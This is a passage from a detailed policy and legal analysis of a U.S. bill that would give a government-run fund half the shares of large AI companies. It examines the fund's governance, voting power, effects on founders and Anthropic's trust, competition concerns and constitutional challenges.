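The bill bars the Fund from giving money to an insolvent AI company or spending money to prevent one from failing. This ban covers only the Fund's money, so Congress could still rescue a company with ordinary tax revenue or borrowed money, as it did for banks in 2008. Congress could also repeal the ban at any time. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government incentives to make sure the companies never failed. The yearly payment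 would strengthen those incentives, since the collapse of a large AI company would reduce every voter's check.

The equity tax could also make a private rescue harder. Suppose an AI company's shares were worthless and an investor offered to put in $20 million. The company would have to give the Fund a new share for each one it sold, so the investor would own at most half of a company worth about $20 million. Few people would pay $20 million for $10 million of stock unless they expected the company's value to more than double. They might lend instead, but a company close to failure usually has too much debt already. Its managers would then have good reason to ask Congress for help.

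## How much control the government would have

The Commission would cast the Fund's votes, so the government's control over an AI company would depend on who the commissioners were and what they could do with half of the company's votes.

### The seven commissioners

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Commission would be part of the Treasury Department. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing each one from a list that a congressional leader had drawn up:

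| Seat | Who draws up the list | Committee whose leaders must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate Majority Leader | None |
| Vice-chair | House Speaker | None |
| Representative of labor | Senate Majority Leader | Senate labor committee |
| Experienced manager of a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | House Speaker | House Ways and Means |
| Someone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Commerce |
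| Someone with experience in privacy and data protection | House Speaker | House Judiciary |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Armed Services |

The U.S. Senate summary reserves the AI seat for someone with "AI safety expertise". The bill's text is looser, so a product manager who had never worked on safety would qualify.

The Majority Leader would supply four lists of names and the Speaker three. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the names as "bipartisan", but both leaders normally belong to their chamber's majority party, and in the 119th Congress both are Republicans. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the committee chair and the committee's senior minority-party member, but they could ignore the advice. For the other two seats, the chair and vice-chair, they would not have to consult anyone.

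No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Independents could fill the other three seats, so the rule wouldn't reserve them for the opposition. Sanders, for example, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and he would not count as a Democrat under this rule.

The lists would restrain a President most when the other party controlled Congress. If one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders in Congress could send the names the President wanted. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list. A leader could submit fifty names and leave the choice to the President, or submit one and in effect make the appointment, subject to the Senate's consent.

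Commissioners would serve five-year terms. If the courts upheld the bill's limit on removal, the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and not for how they voted at a company such as Nvidia. But the terms are not staggered, so the first seven would end at about the same time, and whoever was President then could replace the whole Commission within months. Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, have 14-year terms that end in different years. The Commission would also have to consult the Secretary of Labor, whom the President can dismiss at will, about managing the Fund.

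The bill sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners, but these do not apply to the people the Commission would send to companies' boards. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents could not own any part of a covered company or sit on its board. Nobody could join the Commission within two years of working for a covered company, or take a job or pay from one for five years after leaving the Commission. The bill requires only that the people sent to boards be "qualified", which it does not define.

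The government's representatives on company boards would face little public scrutiny. The Commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but the yearly report on board activity would cover only "each commissioner serving on the board", and the bill bars commissioners from serving on boards. The reporting clause seems to be left over from an earlier plan.

Staffing would also be difficult. A commissioner would earn less than $200,000 for a full year's work, and staff pay would be capped at a slightly lower federal rate. AI companies often pay experienced engineers several times that. If the tax covered 100 companies and the Fund won four seats at each, the Commission would need 400 directors.

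The people who would vote the Fund's shares might not be in office when the shares arrived. Existing companies would owe the tax within about 90 days of enactment, but the bill gives congressional leaders no deadline for their lists of candidates. The President would then have 30 days to nominate, and the Senate would have no deadline to confirm. Shareholder meetings are usually valid only if owners of a majority of the votes take part, so many companies could not hold one while the Fund's half was unrepresented.

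### What half of the votes can do

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Continues to Be Only Democrat Willing to Govern on AI*, published before the bill's text was released, described the planned stake as "a controlling share". A 50% stake is one vote short of a majority. The Fund could block a merger or a charter change, because a tied proposal fails, but it would need another shareholder's votes to pass one.

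With half the votes, the Fund would need the support of only one very small shareholder to win, and on many questions it could win alone if some other shareholders didn't vote. Suppose a company has 200 million votes and the Fund holds 100 million. If private owners with 30 million votes don't take part, the Fund wins by 100 million to 70 million. This works wherever the result depends on the votes cast, as it usually does in elections for directors. Mergers and charter changes normally need a majority of all the votes that exist, so the Fund would still need another shareholder's support for those.

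Shareholders have no vote on most of the decisions that worry Sanders, such as when to release a model, how to test it or how many people to lay off. Managers make those decisions under the board's supervision, so seats on the board matter more than votes at the annual meeting.

Sanders had promised equal representation on boards, but the bill would have the Commission elect the "largest number" of directors that its shares entitled it to. That would produce equal representation if companies awarded board seats in proportion to votes, but few do. Usually each share carries a vote for every open seat, so the side with more votes wins them all. In the example above, the government's candidates would win every seat up for election.

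If a founder and a few big investors made sure that every private share voted, the vote for each board seat would end in a tie. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the old directors would then normally stay on, and a court could appoint a custodian to break a lasting deadlock. A reasonable guess is that the two sides would settle for half of the board each, but the bill doesn't guarantee this. Congress could deliver what Sanders promised by adding a sentence that reserved half of each board for the Fund.

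### Founders' high-vote shares

Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to data from finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The equity tax would duplicate every class, halving each private owner's percentage of the votes.

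Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, so he can outvote all the other owners combined. If Meta's separated AI business kept the same classes of shares, he would have about 30% of the votes after the tax, other private owners about 20%, and the Fund 50%. He could not pass anything the Fund opposed, and he could block the Fund only if practically every other private owner voted with him.

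Musk starts with more voting power at SpaceX. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts his share of the votes above 80%, although he has a claim to only about 42% of the company's cash flow. After the tax, he would have a little over 40% of the votes in the separated AI business. He would need nearly all of the remaining 10% or less to tie with the Fund.

The Fund's half of the votes could also grow into a clear majority without any action by the Fund, because high-vote shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when a founder sells them. For example, if a company has 80 million ordinary shares and its founder holds another 20 million shares with ten votes each, the private owners and the Fund would have 280 million votes each after the tax. If the founder then sold everything, the private owners would have 100 million votes, and the Fund would have 74% of the total. Some charters end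 the whole high-vote class when the founder leaves, which would return the Fund to half. At other companies, a founder who wanted to keep the government from gaining control would have to keep their high-vote shares.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic would be a harder case. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, describes two special shares that carry great power but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders would get the only Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who bought shares in the listing would get Class A shares, with one vote each.

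Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic cannot dilute the Class F share by issuing new stock. That would not protect the founders from the equity tax. The tax applies to every kind of stock in a corporation, whether or not it earns money, so Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share to the Fund. The 50.1% belongs to Class F as a whole, so the two Class F shares would presumably split it:

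| Holder | General votes before the tax | General votes after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% | 25.05% |
| Private owners of Class A shares | 49.9% | 24.95% |
| The Fund (both classes) | None | 50% |

The second Class T share would create a deadlock. The Trust and the Fund would each hold one of the two votes that choose most of the board, so neither could elect or remove those directors without the other. The Fund might win some of the remaining seats if enough Class A owners didn't vote, but its shares would not guarantee it any directors, let alone equal representation.

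Disagreement among the founders could give the Fund a majority on general votes. If most of them cannot agree, their Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, half of which the Fund would own. About 12.5 percentage points of the founders' votes would then go to the Fund's side, bringing it to roughly 62.5% even if every private Class A owner opposed it.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would vote through another special class of shares, and the Fund would receive half of that class too, so overruling the Trust would probably require the Commission's consent.

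*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. They act mainly through the directors they choose, as the Commission would. The bill would therefore give Anthropic a second outside overseer with much the same powers as the Trust, but with members picked by politicians. The Trust's current members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a global health charity, and it isn't obvious that commissioners would do the job better.

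Other companies could try to avoid the problem with a contract that gives a founder or a trust the right to choose directors, because the tax duplicates only stock.

### Five goals and a shield against lawsuits

Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even if a single investor put them on the board. The Fund's representatives would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

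The bill does not rank the goals or explain them. Worker welfare could refer to a company's own staff or to everyone whose job its products might replace. A model that answers customer calls could make its developer's employees rich and put thousands of call-center workers out of a job, so a representative would need to know which group's welfare to consider. Solvency is also a minimal goal, since a company can pay its debts while earning almost nothing for its owners.

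Under the bill, advancing these goals would be a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not sue a representative for advancing them, or challenge a board's action on that ground. The American Action Forum takes this to mean that private directors who voted with the government would also be immune from suit. The bill doesn't mention those directors, but because it protects the board's action, shareholders would in practice have little left to sue over.

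The clause also overrides the duties of a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its owners' profits. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Fund representative on its board could put the bill's five goals first.

Reason argued on 19 June that the clause defeats the purpose of the bill, because a business that acts against its own financial interests is unlikely to stay profitable, and so the Fund would fail. The magazine said the clause would force representatives to vote against a company's financial interests. More precisely, they would have to advance the five goals, one of which is solvency, and the clause would protect them if the company lost money as a result.

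Supporters of the bill can reply that the public goals are the reason for taking the stake and justify some loss of value. If the Commission's decisions reduced the companies' combined value of $14 trillion by 10%, the Fund would lose $700 billion and each annual public payment would fall by about $100. Many people would accept that in exchange for safer products or fewer layoffs. Companies also routinely spend money on safety and staff without failing, so Reason's prediction of failure is overstated.

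The reply is weaker for the private owners, who would lose the other $700 billion. Whenever the Commission spent a company's money on a public benefit, the Fund would bear only half the cost, so the Commission would have a reason to buy benefits that aren't worth their full price.

Ending founders' control might also lower the companies' values. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. But investors who believe it is the cause would pay less for a company whose founder had lost control.

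Companies have little experience with directors who may put a mission ahead of investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever set up guardians with such power. One failed spectacularly, another had already gone through a crisis, and the third was Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that the idea can't work, and none involved a guardian who represented a government that owned half of the company.

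### The owner as regulator

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, also wants democratic control of AI, but he told The Center Square that Sanders' approach was "absolutely nutty". He predicted that the "tech oligarchs" would stay in control and that the government would have a conflict of interest when regulating them.

The first argument underestimates the effect of the government's votes, since Zuckerberg and Musk would both lose the power to decide alone. It is more convincing about daily management, because a chief executive with thousands of employees knows far more about a model than a part-time director does, and can often present a plan to the board when it is too late to change it.

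To illustrate the conflict of interest, suppose regulators were considering a safety rule that would reduce Nvidia's value by $100 billion. The Fund would lose $50 billion, and the limit on its yearly payout would fall by $2.5 billion, or about $7 a person. That amount is small, but strict rules for the whole industry could cost each family hundreds of dollars a year, and the companies would tell voters about the loss.

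The government already has a financial interest in these companies' profits because it takes 21% of them in income tax. Adding half of the after-tax profits would raise its claim to about 60%, roughly tripling the existing conflict of interest. The officials who write the rules would not receive the money themselves, but Congress passes the laws on AI and would also decide how to spend the Fund's payout.

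Sanders argues for ownership over regulation because he doesn't expect regulation to happen. He says that any member of Congress who discusses sensible rules will face a barrage of campaign ads funded by the AI industry, according to a Chinese-language news report by 杨, *美参议员桑德斯*. But a Congress too frightened to regulate AI companies is unlikely to take a 50% stake in them. If it did, the industry could spend the same money on the elections that decide who becomes Majority Leader and Speaker, since those two would draw up the lists of commissioners. The Fund's directors might persuade a company's board to stop its political spending, but the founders could still spend their own money.

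Schneier would rather tax the companies and have the government build its own AI, outside the market, as an alternative to theirs. This would avoid most of the conflict, but it would not achieve Sanders' main goal of giving the public a say in what private developers do.

### One owner for every rival

The American Action Forum objects that a single owner with half of every AI company would weaken competition among them. Suppose OpenAI could cut its prices and earn an extra $1 billion by taking customers from Anthropic, which would lose $1.5 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the price cut. The Fund would gain $500 million at OpenAI but lose $750 million at Anthropic, so it would be better off if OpenAI didn't cut its prices. Customers would then pay more than they would have with the price cut.

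Economists disagree about how much shared ownership of competing companies reduces competition. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that large investment funds' stakes in competing airlines had raised American ticket prices by 3% to 7% on the average route, but later researchers disputed the result. The Fund would own far more of each company than those funds do, and it would have representatives on their boards. But its five goals include fair competition and not profit, so the Commission would have less reason than a private investor to protect profits from a price war.

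Index funds legally own shares in almost every pair of competitors, so the think tank overstates the law when it calls common ownership "generally illegal". The Clayton Act has a narrower ban on competitors sharing directors, which antitrust officials have also applied to investors that send different people to the two boards. Sanders' bill would require the Commission to do that throughout the industry. A new law can make an exception to an old one, but the bill never mentions the Clayton Act, so a court would have to decide whether it made one.

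The bill bars the Commission from using its votes at two or more competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. The ban applies even if nobody intended to coordinate, but the bill names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty for violating it. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce it when every representative has the same goals. If the Fund's directors at five companies all voted against the same kind of product, an outsider could not easily tell whether they were following a common instruction or pursuing the same goals independently.

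### Slowing AI development

When he introduced the bill, Sanders said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But the bill gives the Commission only the powers of a shareholder, so it could not order a pause, inspect a model or set a safety standard. The bill also doesn't mention the risk that AI could escape human control, which Sanders had raised in his Senate speech. The closest of the five goals it lists is public safety.

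Those powers could still slow a company down. Representatives who held half the board seats could refuse to approve a new data center, a large loan or an issue of shares, and with one more director's vote they could replace the chief executive. The effect would depend on how soon the company needed the board's approval. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If the board approved no new financing, the company could keep going for a while, but probably not for many years unless its profits grew very quickly.

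Slowing any one company would do little if its rivals kept going. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators on its own, but would accept other limits on the pace of development only if they applied across the industry. He also reads it to mean that Anthropic is warning investors it will lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI.

The Fund would be unusually well placed to solve this problem because it would have half of the votes at every large American developer, but the ban on coordination appears to forbid it from doing so. If the Commission had its directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's separated AI company insist on six months of safety testing before each release, that would affect when the three released competing products. Setting release dates is surely competitive conduct, even if a defender could argue that safety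 testing is not. The clause that meets the objection about competition therefore blocks the most effective use of the Fund's power over safety. An exception for safety measures would fix this, but it would also give the companies a respectable excuse to slow down together and charge more.

The Commission might get around the ban through the chipmakers. The ban covers only votes at companies that compete with each other, and Nvidia supplies AI developers without competing with most of them. The Fund's directors at Nvidia could press it to sell its best chips only to developers that had passed safety tests. Developers that refused the tests would turn to AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. The Fund would have half the votes there too, but using them to demand the same condition would probably break the ban.

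## Whether the Constitution would allow it

The bill would have to survive in court before the Commission could use any of these powers. Congress's researchers have said very little about whether it would.

### One sentence from the Congressional Research Service

*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* is a two-page report, dated 28 August 2026, from the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress. Most of it covers the AI boom, earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies, and ways to share AI wealth, from a universal basic income to public funds. It also lists stakes the government already has in private companies, such as Intel.

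Eva Su, the specialist in financial economics who wrote the report, addressed the legal question in one sentence. She wrote that if the bill became law, companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality". She did not name a clause of the Constitution, cite a case or predict who would win.

The Indian news agency IANS (2026) put this more strongly, describing a report that "warns the measure could face constitutional challenges". Companies would almost certainly sue over any law that cost them trillions of dollars, so expecting a lawsuit doesn't imply expecting it to succeed. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom* (2026) reported the sentence accurately but also credited Su with a list of choices for Congress that she did not include, such as whether the government should be a passive investor.

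Su's summary of the bill also needs correcting. She called the transfer of shares "one-time", but the tax would also apply to shares issued later. She wrote that the Fund "will directly pay out to the public", but Congress would have to pass an appropriation first.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. If the courts ruled that the equity tax was a taking, the government would normally have to pay the shares' market value. That would be about $7 trillion by Sanders' estimate, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

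Sanders' best precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and experts had told the legislature that young oysters needed old shells to grow on. A 1927 law made oyster packers give the state 10% of their empty shells or, if the state preferred, the same value in money. One firm argued that this was a taking. The Court disagreed because Maryland could have charged the firm 10% of the shells' value in cash, and collecting the shells instead made little difference to a packer who wanted them only to sell.

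His opponents would rely on the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, a federal program made growers set aside part of their crop for the government without payment. Growers received any profit the government made from those raisins, but there was none in one of the two years at issue. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty. The Court ruled for the Hornes, with eight of the nine justices agreeing that the program was a taking because ownership of actual raisins passed to the government.

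| | Oyster shells, 1929 | Raisins, 2015 | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portion demanded | 10% | 47% one season, 30% the next | 50% |
| Legal form | State license tax | Federal farm marketing rule | Federal excise tax |
| Payment in cash instead | If the state chose | No | No |
| What the government would do with it | Rebuild the oyster beds | Sell it or give it away | Vote it and fund public payments and services |
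| Result | Valid tax | Taking | Undecided |

Defenders of the bill can answer that the raisin program in *Horne* was not a tax. Two years before *Horne*, the Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* that taxes are not takings. But if Congress could have saved the program by calling it a 47% tax on raisins, *Horne* would give property owners very little protection.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the raisin decision, also read the oyster case narrowly. Under Maryland law, wild oysters had belonged to the state, so the packers were paying for something they had got from the public. Sanders could try to use this argument, because his bill's findings declare AI "a public resource". But nobody owns human knowledge the way Maryland owned the oysters.

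Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, made a fuller case against the plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post he wrote before Sanders released the bill's text. He argued that taking half of a house is still a taking even if the government calls it a tax, because otherwise it could take over anyone's home by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. Somin also stressed that control is a central part of ownership, and that Sanders openly wants control. The oyster case helps Sanders least on this point, since a packer who gave up some shells still ran the business alone.

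Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected a takings lawsuit when they wrote *Sharing the Algorithm*, where they argue that a new share issue "does not confiscate the shares previously held, but simply dilutes their value". They are not neutral about the bill, since Polcz worked on drafting it, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. Dilution does differ from what happened to the raisins, and courts are slower to find a taking when a law only reduces the value of what someone owns. But if a law made the government co-owner of every house, with half the say over its use and half the money from its sale, most judges would call it a taking even though homeowners kept their deeds.

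The professors call fungibility the "most substantial hurdle." Something is fungible if another item of the same kind can replace it, as one dollar can replace another. Under a test they take from the legal scholar Eric Kades, the government is taxing if it demands money or something equally interchangeable, and taking property if it demands a specific thing. They note that investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but that no court has decided whether such shares pass the test.

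Listed shares might pass the test, but the bill also requires shares that nobody can buy on a stock exchange, such as founders' high-vote shares and the special share used to elect most of Anthropic's board. These shares carry the most control. Even passing the test might not be enough, because the raisin growers won their case although raisins are about as fungible as oyster shells.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also rely on special assessments, which are charges on landowners for nearby public works such as drainage. Courts strike down these charges only when they are plainly abusive. The comparison is weak because drainage raises the value of the landowners' property, whereas AI companies would get no comparable benefit from the Fund.

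Sanders' bill does better on three signs of a tax that Ari Glogower, a tax law professor at Northwestern University, identifies in the cases. A charge looks more like a tax if it falls on a broad group, isn't tied to particular property, and funds the general welfare instead of one project. Sanders' charge would cover a whole industry, and Congress could spend the proceeds on almost anything from checks to housing. But companies could pay it only in their own shares, which makes it look more tied to particular property.

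Another tax scholar, Assaf Harpaz of the University of Georgia, raised no constitutional objection in his favorable review of the professors' article (Harpaz 2025, in *SSRN Review & Roundup*). He asked which firms would owe the tax and whether the United States would become less competitive if it acted alone. However, the proposal he reviewed was milder than Sanders' bill, with no fixed rate and no controlling stake.

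Neither side can cite a precedent about company shares. Based on the oyster and raisin cases, the present Court would more likely than not find a taking, because the bill would give the government half of each company, with voting rights, and would not let companies pay in cash. Congress could improve its chances by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose how to pay. But Anthropic, at its June valuation, would owe more than $480 billion, so it would have little real choice. Accepting only non-voting shares, as Baker proposed, would answer Somin's point about control but deny Sanders the board seats he cares about most.

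### An excise or a direct tax

Even a genuine tax could fail if it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion, or divide among the states by population. An excise only has to follow the same rules throughout the country. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempted income taxes from apportionment.

Apportionment would make Sanders' tax impossible to collect. Suppose the covered companies are worth $14 trillion, with $10 trillion of that in California, and the government wants $7 trillion. California has about 11.5% of the country's people, so its companies would owe about $800 billion, or 8% of their value. Companies in the other states would owe the remaining $6.2 trillion but be worth only $4 trillion. States without any AI companies would also owe a share, with no companies to collect it from.

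The courts have never fully settled which taxes are direct. In 1796 the Supreme Court decided that a tax on carriages was not a direct tax, and for the next century it treated few taxes as direct. Then, in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Company* (1895), the Court refused to extend those precedents and struck down a federal income tax. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed the result for income but not for property. In its 2012 decision on health insurance, the Court still counted taxes on personal property as direct. Glogower argues that the founders left the rule vague on purpose, as a compromise.

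The income tax amendment would give Sanders' bill little support, as *Moore v. United States* (2024) shows. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian farm tool supplier. The company kept its profits instead of paying dividends, but a 2017 law taxed the couple about $15,000 on their share. The Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2 because the company had actually earned the income and Congress could treat its owners as having earned it.

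The majority in *Moore* left open whether Congress can tax wealth, or a rise in the value of property before the owner sells it. Four justices, in two separate opinions, said that income must be realized, usually through a sale or payment. A founder who still holds shares that have risen in value hasn't realized that gain. The equity tax would also take half of a company that had always lost money, which is hard to call a tax on income under any definition.

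So the government would have to defend the tax as an excise. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Court accepted a tax measured by corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. The Court has also long treated the estate tax, which takes up to 40% of a large fortune, as an excise on passing property on at death rather than a direct tax on the property. Sanders could argue that his tax likewise falls on the activity of running a large AI business and uses the company's shares only to measure the amount owed.

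But the amount due would hardly depend on that activity. A company with $201 million in yearly AI receipts would give up half of its shares, and so would one with $50 billion. A company that left the AI business a year later would not get its shares back. In a footnote, Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their tax could be an excise but concede that "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax".

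They consider the reach of the apportionment rule "far from certain", and that seems right. The cases support Sanders better here than on takings, but a Court that looked at the tax's effect instead of its name could rule against him. His tax on later share issues is safer because issuing shares is a definite event, like the share buybacks that Congress has taxed since 2023. But that tax would begin only after the initial tax had applied to a company, so it might not stand if the Court struck down the initial tax.

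### When companies could sue

Calling the charge a tax would give the government a practical advantage. The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 generally stops people from suing to block a federal tax before they pay it, so a company might have to hand over half its shares and then sue for a refund. The case could take years, and the Commission would vote the shares in the meantime. If the company won, a court could cancel the shares, but it couldn't easily revive a merger the Commission had blocked or reinstate a chief executive who had been replaced.

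The Supreme Court let the Hornes keep their raisins and raise the takings argument as a defense against the fine. An AI company could similarly refuse to issue shares, but it would risk the bill's higher 60% rate if it lost.

Shareholders might be able to sue sooner. They could not claim a refund because they would not owe the tax themselves. In *South Carolina v. Regan* (1984), the Court allowed an early lawsuit by a state that had no other way to challenge a tax law. But the Court might not do the same for Nvidia's shareholders, because Nvidia could bring a refund case that protected their interests.

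### Overriding charters and directors' duties

Companies would have a weaker case against the parts of the bill that override state corporate law. The Senate text would require a company to issue shares to the Fund regardless of its charter, and would let the Fund's representatives put the bill's five goals ahead of duties they would otherwise owe under state law.

States write most corporate law, but the Constitution does not reserve the subject to them. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which plainly includes selling AI across the country, and valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), the Supreme Court described state law as governing a company's internal affairs except where federal law expressly gives directors other responsibilities. The bill is explicit enough to fall within that exception.

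Congress has changed the way boards work before. Since 1940, it has required at least 40% of the directors of most mutual funds to be independent of the funds' managers. After the Enron accounting scandal, it required listed companies to have independent directors oversee their audits.

Those laws were meant to protect shareholders, whereas Sanders' bill would let some directors act against shareholders' financial interests. Opponents can object to this difference, but it doesn't show that Congress lacks the power to pass the bill. The bill also wouldn't break the rule against Congress giving orders to state governments, because its requirements apply to companies. The Constitution's ban on laws impairing contracts applies only to states.

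The objection would be more useful in a takings case. Investors bought shares that came with a vote on important changes to the company and a right to sue disloyal directors. The bill would reduce or remove both, which would help investors argue that the government had taken more than money. These are inferences from cases about other laws, and neither Somin's post nor the professors' article works through the question.

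### Firing the commissioners

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection against removal that the bill gives its commissioners. The bill allows them to be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same grounds as in the 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without giving any of those reasons. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the President must be able to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected the FTC and many other independent agencies.

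It is less clear whether the Commission would exercise executive power. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists all three as executive functions. Sanders' Commission would do none of them. The Treasury would write the tax rules, and the FTC would enforce the separation of companies. The Commission would manage investments and vote shares, and its lawyers could argue that any large investor does the same.

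But the Court also described executive power more broadly, as carrying out "a congressional mandate against private parties". The Commission would use federal property to push private companies towards goals Congress had chosen. It would also be part of the Treasury Department, which answers to the President. A court applying *Slaughter* would therefore probably strike down the protection, although the decision concerned only the FTC.

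Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in their defense of the bill, described the Commission as "modeled on the Federal Reserve" and shielded from political pressure. The Federal Reserve kept its protection. The Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, on the same day it decided Slaughter's case. The five-to-four decision left in place an order keeping her in office until her lawsuit ends, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Federal Reserve's different treatment to its "distinct historical tradition", which the Court traces to the First and Second Banks of the United States.

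A fund for AI shares has no such tradition. The closest link is the Second Bank. The government owned a fifth of it, and the President appointed five of its 25 directors. That is a precedent for owning part of a company and sitting on its board, but not for protecting the officials who vote the government's shares. Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in her dissent that the majority hadn't explained how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble those early banks. Sanders' lawyers could try to use that uncertainty, though they would need at least two votes from the majority.

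If the Court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, the Commission itself would probably survive. In 2020 the Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but let the agency continue. A President could then dismiss three of the seven commissioners and leave four allies to vote half of the shares in every large American AI company. The three seats could stay empty for a long time. The President would have to nominate replacements within 30 days of receiving a list of names, but the bill sets no deadline for congressional leaders to send the lists or for the Senate to confirm anyone. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer the bill to voluntary deals between Trump and AI companies partly because they expect the Commission to be independent, an advantage that would be much smaller if the President could dismiss commissioners at will.

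Congress still has some ways to restrain a President. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before an agency can act. Sanders could require five votes, for example, so that no party could act alone, since no more than four commissioners could belong to one party. If the President fired the commissioners outside that party, the Commission could not act until the Senate confirmed new members, and many companies might be unable to hold valid shareholder meetings in the meantime.

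The bill's method of choosing commissioners also has a constitutional weakness. The Constitution gives the President the power to nominate senior officials, and in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Court barred congressional leaders from appointing members of the Federal Election Commission. Under Sanders' bill, the President would appoint the commissioners, but lists from congressional leaders would limit the choice, possibly to a single name. Treating the lists as recommendations would be legally safer, but a President could then ignore them.

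Bearer-Friend and Polcz also considered giving the shares directly to members of the public, which would avoid both the lists and the fight over dismissals. They thought this would compensate people better but give the public less influence over companies, because most shareholders are passive and each person would have only a tiny fraction of the votes.

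## Libertarian and conservative objections, and the bill's supporters

Several critics attacked the bill before Sanders released its text on 18 June. They could rely only on his article and speech of 1 June, which explains some of their mistakes.

### Before and after the text

On 2 June, Reason warned that a fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars could tempt officials to misuse it. It pointed to Russia, where President Vladimir Putin is draining the national wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, but conceded that misuse on that scale was unlikely in America. The bill's text, which came later, made misuse harder because, apart from the Commission's own costs, no money could leave the Fund unless Congress appropriated it. Reason also feared that every advance in AI would need government approval. The bill gives the Commission a shareholder's votes and seats on boards, but no power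 to approve products.

*Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits* (Moran, 2026), a 4 June column on the conservative site PJ Media, wrongly described the tax as a one-time tax on AI companies' profits. Sanders had written three days earlier that the tax was "not on the profits" of these companies but payable in stock.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, objected mainly to politicians having this much power. Its early June article *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* argued that governments' past behavior gave people little reason to trust them with AI. Another article, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (9 June 2026), called the tax "a euphemism for confiscation" and valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. Half of Nvidia alone would be worth roughly that much, so the estimate must leave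 out some companies the bill covers.

Before the bill's text appeared, the R Street Institute predicted in an essay that putting the government in charge of business decisions would end in "spectacular failure". Under the bill, though, managers would still run the companies, with the Fund's representatives on their boards. In a second essay, written after the text came out, R Street misread the bill as a tax on gross receipts that would take money AI companies now reinvest. Receipts only determine which companies owe the tax. A 50% tax on OpenAI's receipts would have cost it about $6.5 billion in 2025, but the equity tax would take no cash.

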